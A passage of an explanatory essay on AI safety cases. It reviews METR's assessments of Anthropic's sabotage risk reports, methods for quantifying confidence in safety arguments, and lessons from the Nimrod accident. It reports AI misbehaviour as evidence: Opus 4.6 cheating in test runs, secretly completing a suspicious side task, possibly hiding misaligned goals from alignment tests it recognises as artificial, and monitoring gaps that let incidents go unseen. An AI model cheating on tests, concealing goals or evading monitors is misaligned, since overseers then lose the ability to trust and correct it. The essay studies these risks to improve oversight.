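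METR also grades each problem it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful doubt about a claim but, in METR's view, does not change the key conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough to affect that conclusion.

This scheme separates judgments that a single verdict would combine, but it is easy to misread. "Sufficient" information means that Anthropic has presented its evidence clearly, which is a much lower standard than accountants use for sufficient evidence. Whether an issue counts as critical depends partly on what METR knows from other sources. If METR has its own reasons to believe a conclusion, even a very weak argument for it may contain no critical issues. None of the three reviews found any critical issues.

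### One interview and a corrected answer

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of the three. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR accepted the first claim, mostly accepted the other two, and agreed that the overall risk was low.

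METR's review led Anthropic to change the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original issues than the totals suggest.

METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about misbehaving. If it had, the model might have learned to leave such thoughts out, and innocent-looking reasoning would be weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

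The first answer was unreliable, though nothing suggests it was dishonest. Auditors look for evidence beyond people's answers for this reason. METR tried to check the company's other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model. In financial auditing terms, much of this evidence came from inquiry, though METR did see internal documents and samples of test data.

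### Agreeing with the whole and doubting a part

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined the same kind of argument for Opus 4.6. "Misaligned" goals are ones the developer didn't intend.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous misaligned goals | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly |
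| Its alignment tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| Limits on its covert reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| **The risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible** | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

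METR accepted that the tests found no evidence of dangerous goals. That finding is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden such goals, and METR was uncertain about this. It expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that the test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this evaluation awareness affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the alignment tests had missed. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

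METR still agreed with the overall conclusion because a model with hidden goals would also need the ability to act on them undetected. But it thought the evidence for limits on that ability was thin too. By March, people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident without that record.

Some of METR's smaller judgements show that the same fact can ease one concern and raise another. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

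Another question was whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training exercises for any that rewarded seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them. The failures could be harmless, or the affected exercises could be the ones most worth checking. Anthropic had people look through those exercises, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

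After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. It then fully agreed with the claim about training but was still unsure of the claim about hiding goals. Better explanations can resolve doubts about an argument, but resolving this one required new experiments.

### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic's February risk report also considered the danger that AI could automate research and development, allowing technology to advance too fast for society to manage. It rated the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 as very low. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and therefore couldn't fully automate AI research. Anthropic treated the ability to automate AI research as an early sign of whether a model could automate other fields.

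Most of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer support the claim that the model lacked this ability, because it had scored above the thresholds meant to rule it out. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". The case rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

The central question was whether better tools and software could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model would struggle with week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection.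 The risk report then gave the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

The first answers were published in the system card. The risk report gave only the final result, which was wrong. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but the person still hadn't said no. METR rated the miscount a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

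METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found a more basic problem with the survey's answer options, which could not show that the risk was very low. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether all 16 people thought there was a 40 per cent chance or no chance at all. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people write in a number.

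Anthropic also followed up only on the five answers that implied more risk, though some of the other eleven people might have misunderstood the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic intended. If people make mistakes in both directions, this corrects only the ones that exaggerate the risk. Employees may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had pushed hard, so it called this a minor issue. That seems lenient, since the follow-up reduced the number of answers implying more risk from five out of 16 to none. Anthropic could have asked all 16 people again in the same words, or had an outsider do it, and published both sets of answers.

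The wording may have influenced people as well. The survey's opening line described it as a main input for ruling the dangerous level of ability in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments had also made METR sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. The sample was small too. By the formula for clean tests, even a genuine result of none out of 16 is compatible with about 17 per cent of all technical staff holding the opposite view, if the 16 were a random sample.

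Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. METR thought AI research was probably a good early sign for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly. It also pointed out that research could speed up dramatically without full automation, for instance if AI systems ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

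METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would also have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the issues critical.

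The criticism still matters, although anyone deciding what to do about Opus 4.6 should use all the available evidence, and together it supported Anthropic. The months of public use came after the release, so they couldn't have informed the decision to release the model. Anthropic also expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. If it had used the same survey for a model with a 40 per cent chance of crossing it, and its staff had judged that chance correctly, the result would again have been "none".

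The value of a piece of evidence depends on how likely it would have been if the claim were false. If the billing firm's accountant approves every invoice without reading it, most of the invoices will be correct, but her approval is not evidence that any of them is, because she would have approved an incorrect one too.

An outside assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, follows the same pattern. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* uses only public evidence and agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. But it notes that the company may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, the human comparison group also had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources. The review says this level of testing is probably too shallow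 for more powerful models.

### What does "no incident since release" show?

Both of METR's 2026 reviews rely partly on the absence of bad news. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely bad news would have been if the model were dangerous.

Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would have had an 80 per cent chance of causing a visible incident by now, the absence of incidents should lower her estimate to about 1 per cent. If a dangerous model would have had only a 10 per cent chance of causing one, her estimate should fall only to about 4.5 per cent.

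By this reasoning, METR's conclusion was better supported in May than in March. If Opus 4.6 could replace researchers, many companies would have had a strong commercial reason to use it that way, and some would have talked about it. A clean record is weaker evidence that a model has no hidden goals, because a model that is good at hiding them would also have a clean record, at least until it had a reason to act.

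A record without incidents is also weak evidence if little of the activity was monitored. In March, METR urged Anthropic to expand automatic monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from about 10 per cent coverage to nearly 100. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, partly because of some cyber incidents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, these incidents all happened in a kind of use where only 0.2 per cent of the activity was sampled for monitoring. If a random sample of that size were the only means of detection, it would miss all of 100 separate incidents about 82 per cent of the time. The new estimate also covers later models, so it doesn't show that METR was wrong about Opus 4.6.

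The August report also revealed a larger gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The February risk report listed these filters among Anthropic's protections while the gap was still open. A filter that isn't running raises no alarms, so the lack of alarms was no evidence of how people were using the platforms.

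In its 2025 review, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and to test its monitors against known cases of bad behaviour. The billing firm could test its staff in a similar way by planting 20 wrong totals in a batch of draft invoices. A month without reported errors is good evidence that the agent is making few of them if the staff catch 19 of the planted errors, but not if they catch four.

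## How far can a safety case be trusted?

Even if every piece of the billing firm's evidence would satisfy an auditor, the firm still has to combine the pieces into one argument. Its case for the agent depends on five claims: the checks in its trial correctly identified the faulty repairs, next year's bugs will resemble last year's, the reviewing engineer misses no more than one in twenty of the agent's errors, she will stay that careful on busy days, and no change will reach the invoices without her approval. If any of these is false, the firm can no longer justify claiming fewer than one faulty change in a thousand.

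Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of five claims. If the claims are independent, meaning that whether one is true has no bearing on the others, her confidence that all five are true should be 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. But she may not know how the claims are related. In the worst case, no two of them could be false together, so the five 5 per cent chances of error add up to 25 per cent and her confidence should be 75 per cent. In the best case, all five would be false in exactly the same circumstances, so her confidence should stay at 95 per cent.

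Real safety cases contain many claims. If a case depends on fifty independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 8 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it is only about 61 per cent.

The 77 per cent is not the probability that the agent is good enough, because a good agent can have a bad argument behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that allows for this:

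*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

Here *P* is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*₁ is the risk if it is, and *R*₂ is the risk if it isn't. If the agent's error rate is one in a thousand if the argument is correct and one in a hundred if it isn't, the firm should expect about three errors in a thousand changes, three times its limit. Three-quarters of those expected errors come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The firm would therefore gain more by checking the argument's five claims than by halving the error rate in its trial.

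### When two pieces of evidence count as one

The five claims form a chain, but a developer can also support a single claim in two ways. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that should contain no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run in normal use. Testing gives 95 per cent confidence that there is none, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubts can be multiplied. 5 per cent of 10 per cent is 0.5 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. If static analysis only rules out problems that testing has already ruled out, confidence stays at 95 per cent.

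The billing firm might run a second trial on fresh bugs, but the same program would grade both trials. If the trials were independent and each alone left a doubt of 10 per cent, together they would leave 1 per cent. If nine-tenths of the doubt about each trial concerns the shared grader, the second trial reduces the total only to about 9 per cent, and twenty more trials wouldn't get it below 9. Spending an afternoon regrading some of the repairs by hand might reduce it further.

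Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, *E*₂, adds to a first, *E*₁, in support of a claim *C*:

P(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

The bottom right-hand term is the probability the assessor gave the second result after seeing the first. If the firm was already 98 per cent sure that the second trial would go well, a good result can raise its confidence in the claim by only about a fiftieth, for example from 90 per cent to about 92.

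It is easy to miscalculate how much doubt about independence should reduce confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply their 99.5 per cent confidence from testing and static analysis combined by their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that second figure is 90 per cent, the result is 89.5 per cent, and they conclude that diversity adds little when independence is in doubt. But testing alone gave 95 per cent, and a clean static analysis can hardly be a reason to trust the program less. If the assessor instead uses 95 per cent for the case where the methods are not independent, the result is about 99 per cent.

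### Doubts first, numbers last

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter way of building and assessing safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such probability calculations should come only at the end.

The assessor first checks that each step in the argument is as close to deductive as possible, so that if the smaller claims and the side-claim are true, the larger claim must be true. Evidence is never certain, so the assessor then decides whether it is strong enough to treat the claim it supports as true, mainly by asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

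The final probability can be high even when the evidence is weak. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, which uses made-up numbers, passing the tests raises the assessor's confidence that a program is correct only from 98.5 to 99.5 per cent, and an incorrect program would pass a third of the time. The main weakness is the test oracle, which decides whether each output is right. The argument had assumed that the oracle was correct.

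The next step is to search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. Some challenge a claim directly, as another customer's complaint about doubled invoices would for the billing firm. Others challenge the claim's evidence, as a fault in the grader would, or the step from the evidence to the claim, as a change in the mix of bugs would. The firm has to investigate each defeater as a small argument with its own evidence. Until it has refuted the defeater, or changed the agent or the argument to deal with it, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. This is stricter than METR's scoring, under which a reviewer can doubt several claims and still agree with the conclusion.

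Some doubts will remain. The firm may accept a doubt as residual if it can show that the chance of being wrong about it, combined with the worst that could result, is below a set threshold. Small doubts can add up, so someone has to count them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets the goal of "indefeasible confidence", which means that no credible new information would change the decision. This is a very high standard for a general-purpose AI model because important facts often come out after release, such as the fact that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had not been running on its contractors' platforms.

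The assessor calculates confidence only after that. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply confidences or add up doubts at every step, but in 2025 they stopped recommending this for general use because it gives very low confidence for almost any large argument. They now choose the calculation based on how the claims are related. The table applies several of their formulas to the same three claims, held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence.

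| How the three claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average the confidences | 85% |
| The strongest covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
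| Each removes the same doubts in a different, independent way | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

An assessor who picks the wrong row can become nearly certain of a weak case without any new evidence. Averaging is especially tempting when a safety case has a branch for each kind of danger. It gives the right answer if only one of the dangers will arise and the assessor wants the probability that the developer has dealt with it, but a model with millions of users is likely to encounter them all.

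### A week to stop a new kind of attack

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the 2024 cyber template. They chose the template's claim about novel attacks, which had no supporting argument, and wrote a hypothetical one. In it, the developer would detect any novel attack within one day, revise the safety case within five, and take the system offline within one more. If these steps follow each other without delay, the system will be offline within a week. Another part of the argument is that no attack will do more than $1 billion of damage in that time, because no past attack of a novel kind has. Supporting this claim would require a good reason to think that attacks using AI would be no faster or more destructive than earlier ones.

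The one-week claim depends on three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these seven confidences between 60 and 90 per cent. Multiplying them gives about 17 per cent confidence in the one-week claim, while adding up the doubts leaves zero. Reaching 95 per cent would require about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven. They expect that to be extremely difficult for any of the seven, and this argument is only a fragment of a much larger case.

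Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example with their new method. They concluded that multiplication is exactly right for it, because each step depends on the one before. The figure is therefore low because the argument requires every step to hold, and a more sophisticated formula won't raise it.

Both defeaters that Barrett and colleagues list are plausible. Novel cyberattacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks, and managers under pressure to keep the system running may not follow the shutdown procedure. A team with limited time has to decide which doubt to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would begin with any that threaten the logic or could force a major redesign. They score the rest by adding the probability that the doubt is justified to the confidence the team would gain by refuting it, then dividing by the effort required. In their example, the doubt about detection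 scores 1.38 and the doubt about shutdown scores 0.85. The probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65, but the gains in confidence are only 0.08 and 0.03, so the ranking depends almost entirely on guesses about probability and effort. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to check how much the weights matter.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the probabilities less dependent on one person's opinion. They used the Delphi method, in which several experts make estimates, read one another's reasons and revise, but with language models as the experts. This makes the exercise easy to repeat and leaves a record of the reasoning. Other people can reproduce the estimate, but it could still be wrong. The models may have learned the same mistakes from the same texts, in which case their agreement is another example of several pieces of evidence counting as little more than one.

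Two problems remain. First, under either of the older calculations, a developer that discovers an overlooked danger and adds an honest claim about it lowers its score, so the more thorough case looks worse. Assurance 2.0 allows manual corrections for this, but they are subjective. Second, if the team can't fully refute the doubt about detection, it must assess the remaining risk, and it can't easily do that for attacks nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society could withstand an attack that the developer failed to notice.

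### Do the calculations work?

Many people who write or review safety cases distrust numerical methods for assessing confidence in them. Barrett and colleagues cite a study based on interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in a safety case. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; journal version 2017) gives good reasons for the scepticism. The two NASA researchers reviewed twelve techniques. They reproduced each inventor's own example where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer still made sense. For nine of the twelve, they found a case in which it did not. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable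 for the purpose.

One of the examples concerns a system that is safe if its developer has eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 per cent to 86 per cent. Other techniques gave high confidence to an argument in which 19 claims were well supported and a twentieth had almost no support. An AI developer using one of these techniques could get a good score for a model it had tested thoroughly for everything except, say, cyberattacks.

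The results can also depend on how the author divides up the argument. With one claim at 95 per cent and another at 50, the average is 72.5 per cent. If the author splits the first claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9.

Ten of the twelve proposals had no empirical test. For one of the other two, the inventors ran an experiment with 31 master's students and used the students' answers both to set the technique's parameters and to judge its accuracy. For the other, the inventors showed a presentation to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom then agreed that the technique would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to put a critical system into service. Their counterexamples don't prove that the techniques are worse than unaided judgement, which is also fallible,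 and only a controlled experiment or a historical study could settle that question.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples don't affect Assurance 2.0, because an assessor would reject such arguments before calculating anything. They say nobody could accept a hazard list with a 0.01 per cent chance of being complete, and that even if someone did, their formula would give 0.009 per cent confidence that the system is safe. They call the division into ten claims contrived, since each smaller claim would normally have less evidence behind it and so deserve less confidence.

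This answers the extreme examples. It is less convincing when an assessor has wrongly accepted a claim, because then everything depends on her earlier judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples, the kinds of support that Graydon and Holloway found insufficient.

The numbers can still be useful for comparison. If refuting one defeater would raise the result far more than refuting another, the firm has learned something about its argument even if it doesn't believe either result. Verbal judgements can also mislead people. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the assessment "fair chance" in different ways. As an example of numbers misleading people, they cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical estimates of risk while engineers had serious concerns about how its seals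 would behave in the cold.

### The Nimrod had a safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

The aircraft maker BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review of the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. When BAE presented its part of the work as finished, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years,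 and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

The clean record was weak evidence of safety, because the duct and the refuelling equipment could exist side by side for many years without a fire. A lack of incidents since an AI model's release is similarly weak evidence.

Critics and defenders of safety cases can both cite the Nimrod. Its safety case was large and expensive, but it failed to identify the danger that destroyed the aircraft and may have reassured people who would otherwise have worried. Haddon-Cave concluded, however, that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. He wanted shorter, clearer documents, written with help from the people who operated the equipment.

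Feakins and colleagues take up his warning about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes. It is much easier for a regulator to check that a safety case exists and has all its sections than to check whether its writers really looked for problems.

### Does arguing for safety make people look away from danger?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is more fundamental than poor workmanship. In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification, she argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes or wants to prove. She proposed asking them instead to find out how the system could be unsafe.

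Arguing that a system is safe and looking for ways it could fail are different tasks in practice, because people rarely have time to deal with every danger, as a complete argument for safety must. If the billing firm asks an engineer to support the claim that the agent handles refunds correctly, she will probably look for refunds it handled correctly and find plenty. If the firm asks her to make the agent issue a wrong refund, she will try one in a foreign currency on the last day of the tax year. Her skills and the agent are the same in both cases, but only the second task is likely to lead her to a refund the agent gets wrong.

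Bias can also affect which results people check. While preparing a risk report, for example, Anthropic followed up only the survey answers that implied more risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Calling a document a risk report instead of a safety case therefore doesn't remove the temptation to check results selectively.

Leveson's mechanism is plausible, but there is little comparative evidence on how much harm safety cases do or whether they do more good. Buhl and colleagues support using safety cases for AI but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of their effectiveness, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Practitioners know the work best, but many of them have built careers on it, and they can't count the accidents that safety cases have prevented.

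A good comparison would also be hard to arrange. Major accidents are so rare that comparing a few plants with safety cases to a few without would show little. Before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret because industries usually adopted safety cases after a disaster, along with many other reforms. The safety case was only one of Lord Cullen's many recommendations after Piper Alpha, so if offshore work became safer afterwards, safety cases could account for most of the improvement or very little of it. Examples such as the missing shutdown valves that one oil company found while preparing its case, and the fire risk that the Nimrod team missed, show that a safety case can help and that it can fail, but not which happens more often.

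### Would AI companies write good ones?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that AI companies will produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful systems arrive soon. He wrote in 2025 that companies were unlikely, within about four years, to secure their models against the most capable attackers or to rule out scheming well enough. He also thought a company that couldn't make a strong case was unlikely to slow down on its own. This second prediction matters more for policy, because a requirement that no company can meet is useful only if companies are prepared to stop when they fail to meet it.

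Greenblatt's other worry, which is close to Leveson's, is that writing safety cases would be bad for researchers' thinking because it requires them to argue that a model is safe. He would rather have companies publish reports on the risks and the relevant evidence, partly because experts disagree so widely about how large the risks are. He is also concerned that people will build tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but would change nobody's actions if the results were bad.

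Joshua Clymer, the lead author of two of the AI safety-case papers described earlier, has had the opposite experience. He says that working on safety cases made him think harder about failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur once millions of people use a system. Both effects could be real. Writing a demanding argument may help a researcher with no product to sell notice her assumptions, but it may help an employee with a release date next week defend them. Clymer, too, prefers risk reports in the near term, since they are less work and easier to introduce politically.

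Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Their complaint is largely about timing. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and testing it by firing birds into it is one step among many. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model, and the argument for its safety is that tests have found nothing bad enough to prevent its release.

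A developer has more ways to reduce a risk if it starts the safety case during design. If it is worried that its model could help with chemical weapons, it could remove some dangerous documents from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters, and record which risks remain and who has accepted them. Once the model is finished, removing the documents would mean training it again. The billing firm could test whether its agent ever deletes a customer database, but if it had started the safety case during design, it might have decided not to give the agent permission to delete one.

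Most published AI examples deserve this criticism, though they are sketches of arguments and don't record everything a company did. Feakins and colleagues also credit the examples with rigorous methods of evaluation. Their own alternative is at an early stage too. It covers two dangers, deceptive behaviour and weapons capabilities, and takes its evidence from existing research. It gives a better account of where safety measures belong, but it can't fill the gaps in the science. Engineers know which alloys can withstand a given temperature, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which training decisions reliably prevent a model from scheming.

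In the 2025 paper *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argued that writing and reviewing safety cases would help companies keep many of the safety commitments they had already made. A safety case sets out an argument that a company's board, its customers or an outside reviewer can assess, and developers can revise it as the technology changes. The paper also lists many open questions, including technical ones about training.

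Hilton and colleagues partly answer the complaint about timing, because they discuss steps during development and suggest that a company might write a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that separate cases would break up a process whose stages affect one another. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems, and think these arguments probably matter more for more capable ones. For example, a filter against dangerous requests does little if staff forget to switch it on, and that mistake matters more when the model is more capable.

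On bias, Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case should assume the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. That puts the burden of proof in the right place, but the author still hopes to find that the system is safe, so the case also needs a reviewer who wants to prove her wrong.

### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

*Assurance 2.0* tries to reduce confirmation bias by having people write countercases, which are arguments for the opposite of a claim. Barrett and colleagues want some of the challengers to come from outside the company, with the explicit goal of finding flaws in the safety case, as a red team does with a model. Insiders are more likely to know about problems such as a shutdown procedure that staff ignore, but they have more to lose by reporting them.

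The Nimrod team had an outside adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off BAE's work without reading BAE's reports. Its independence was of little use because nobody there had examined the work closely enough to challenge it. Anyone appointed to challenge a safety case should therefore have to record what they read and which objections they considered and dropped.

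A completed Assurance 2.0 case also records the defeaters and the developer's responses, which preserves minority opinions that a summary would leave out. Suppose one of the billing firm's engineers believes reviewers will stop reading carefully after a dozen changes, but her colleagues disagree. The firm could record her objection, their reasons for rejecting it, and a result that would prove her right, such as reviewers missing more planted errors in the afternoon than in the morning. If that happens six months later, the firm can consult the record instead of relying on memory.

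But people can also record a problem and then leave it unresolved. The Nimrod's open hazards were on a list, and the aircraft was flown anyway. Under Assurance 2.0, an open defeater would have left the top claim unsupported. That rule is useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay the system and don't relabel every awkward defeater as a residual doubt.

A more radical remedy is the risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested in 2024 that reviewers should read one alongside the developer's safety case, as a judge hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases, but they spend only a sentence on this and don't give the ministry's reasons. They also note that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. Haddon-Cave proposed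 the new name in 2009 to make authors concentrate on risk. The ministry could reasonably have rejected that replacement, and its decision would then be little evidence about the value of having two documents by people who disagree.

Whoever writes a rival risk case would need access to the developer's evidence, and might exaggerate, since their job would be to make the system look dangerous. A busy executive could also be less sure what to believe after reading two long, one-sided documents than after reading one honest assessment. For the billing firm, the risk case could be two pages in which an engineer from another team describes the most likely way for the agent to send a thousand wrong invoices and the evidence that this could happen.

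Researchers could test risk cases without waiting for accidents. They could write a safety case with several known flaws and give it to two groups of reviewers. One group would also receive a risk case written by people who didn't know where the flaws were. If that group found more of the flaws without raising many more false alarms, the result would be stronger evidence for risk cases than the ministry's decision is against them.

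## When does old evidence stop counting?

Suppose the billing firm's case for version 3 of its agent survives every challenge, and six weeks later the developer releases version 4. The test results are still true, but they describe an agent the firm no longer uses. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that nobody can discount an old result by a fixed amount for each month that passes. It is more useful to ask which parts of a conclusion depend on the tested system being similar to the current one. Claims about what a model can't do go out of date especially quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent, although the tools and test set-ups also differed. A finding about people, such as how quickly a reviewer tires, may last much longer.

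Evidence can also expire while the model stays the same.

| What changes | What needs new evidence | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains or fine-tunes the model | The agent's error rate and its resistance to attack | The test tasks and the grader |
| The agent gains a tool for issuing refunds | How much damage an error can do | Its skill at repairing code |
| The agent works for ten hours instead of ten minutes | Whether it keeps to its instructions throughout | Its results on short repairs |
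| Customers in another country start using the product | The error rate under their tax rules | The error rate for existing customers |
| Attackers learn a new technique | The red team's estimate of the effort they need | The error rate on ordinary bug reports |

According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), an update reopens only the steps of the argument whose subject, conditions or assumptions it changes. How much to retest depends partly on the stakes and on how much the developer discloses. If the release notes for version 4 say only "various improvements", the firm can't tell which steps the update affects and should retest more of them. If new versions arrive faster than the firm can test them, the old evidence still doesn't support the reopened steps, and the agent may be impractical for this job.

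Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes keeping a register that gives each piece of evidence an exact configuration, an expiry date and a list of the things it depends on. A change then cancels only the evidence that depends on what changed. He has worked through an example with an invented refund agent, and says that nobody has yet validated the method in practice. The expiry date guards against unannounced changes, but it isn't enough alone. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) points out that evidence often loses its value suddenly. For example, a red team's result with a December expiry date is worth little if someone publishes a working jailbreak in June.

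Going back to version 3 may not make the old evidence valid again either. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that memories and saved files can preserve an update's influence after the update is removed. If version 4 spent a month writing notes for itself, version 3 will now read notes that didn't exist when it was tested.

### From a claim to an alarm

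Buhl and colleagues list among the benefits of a written safety case that it makes it easier to see which conclusions no longer hold when a piece of evidence fails. But someone has to notice the change and reopen the document. Feakins and colleagues cite an older complaint about safety cases that become "shelf-ware". In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for advanced AI, in which each claim has an indicator and the argument is reopened when an indicator crosses its threshold.

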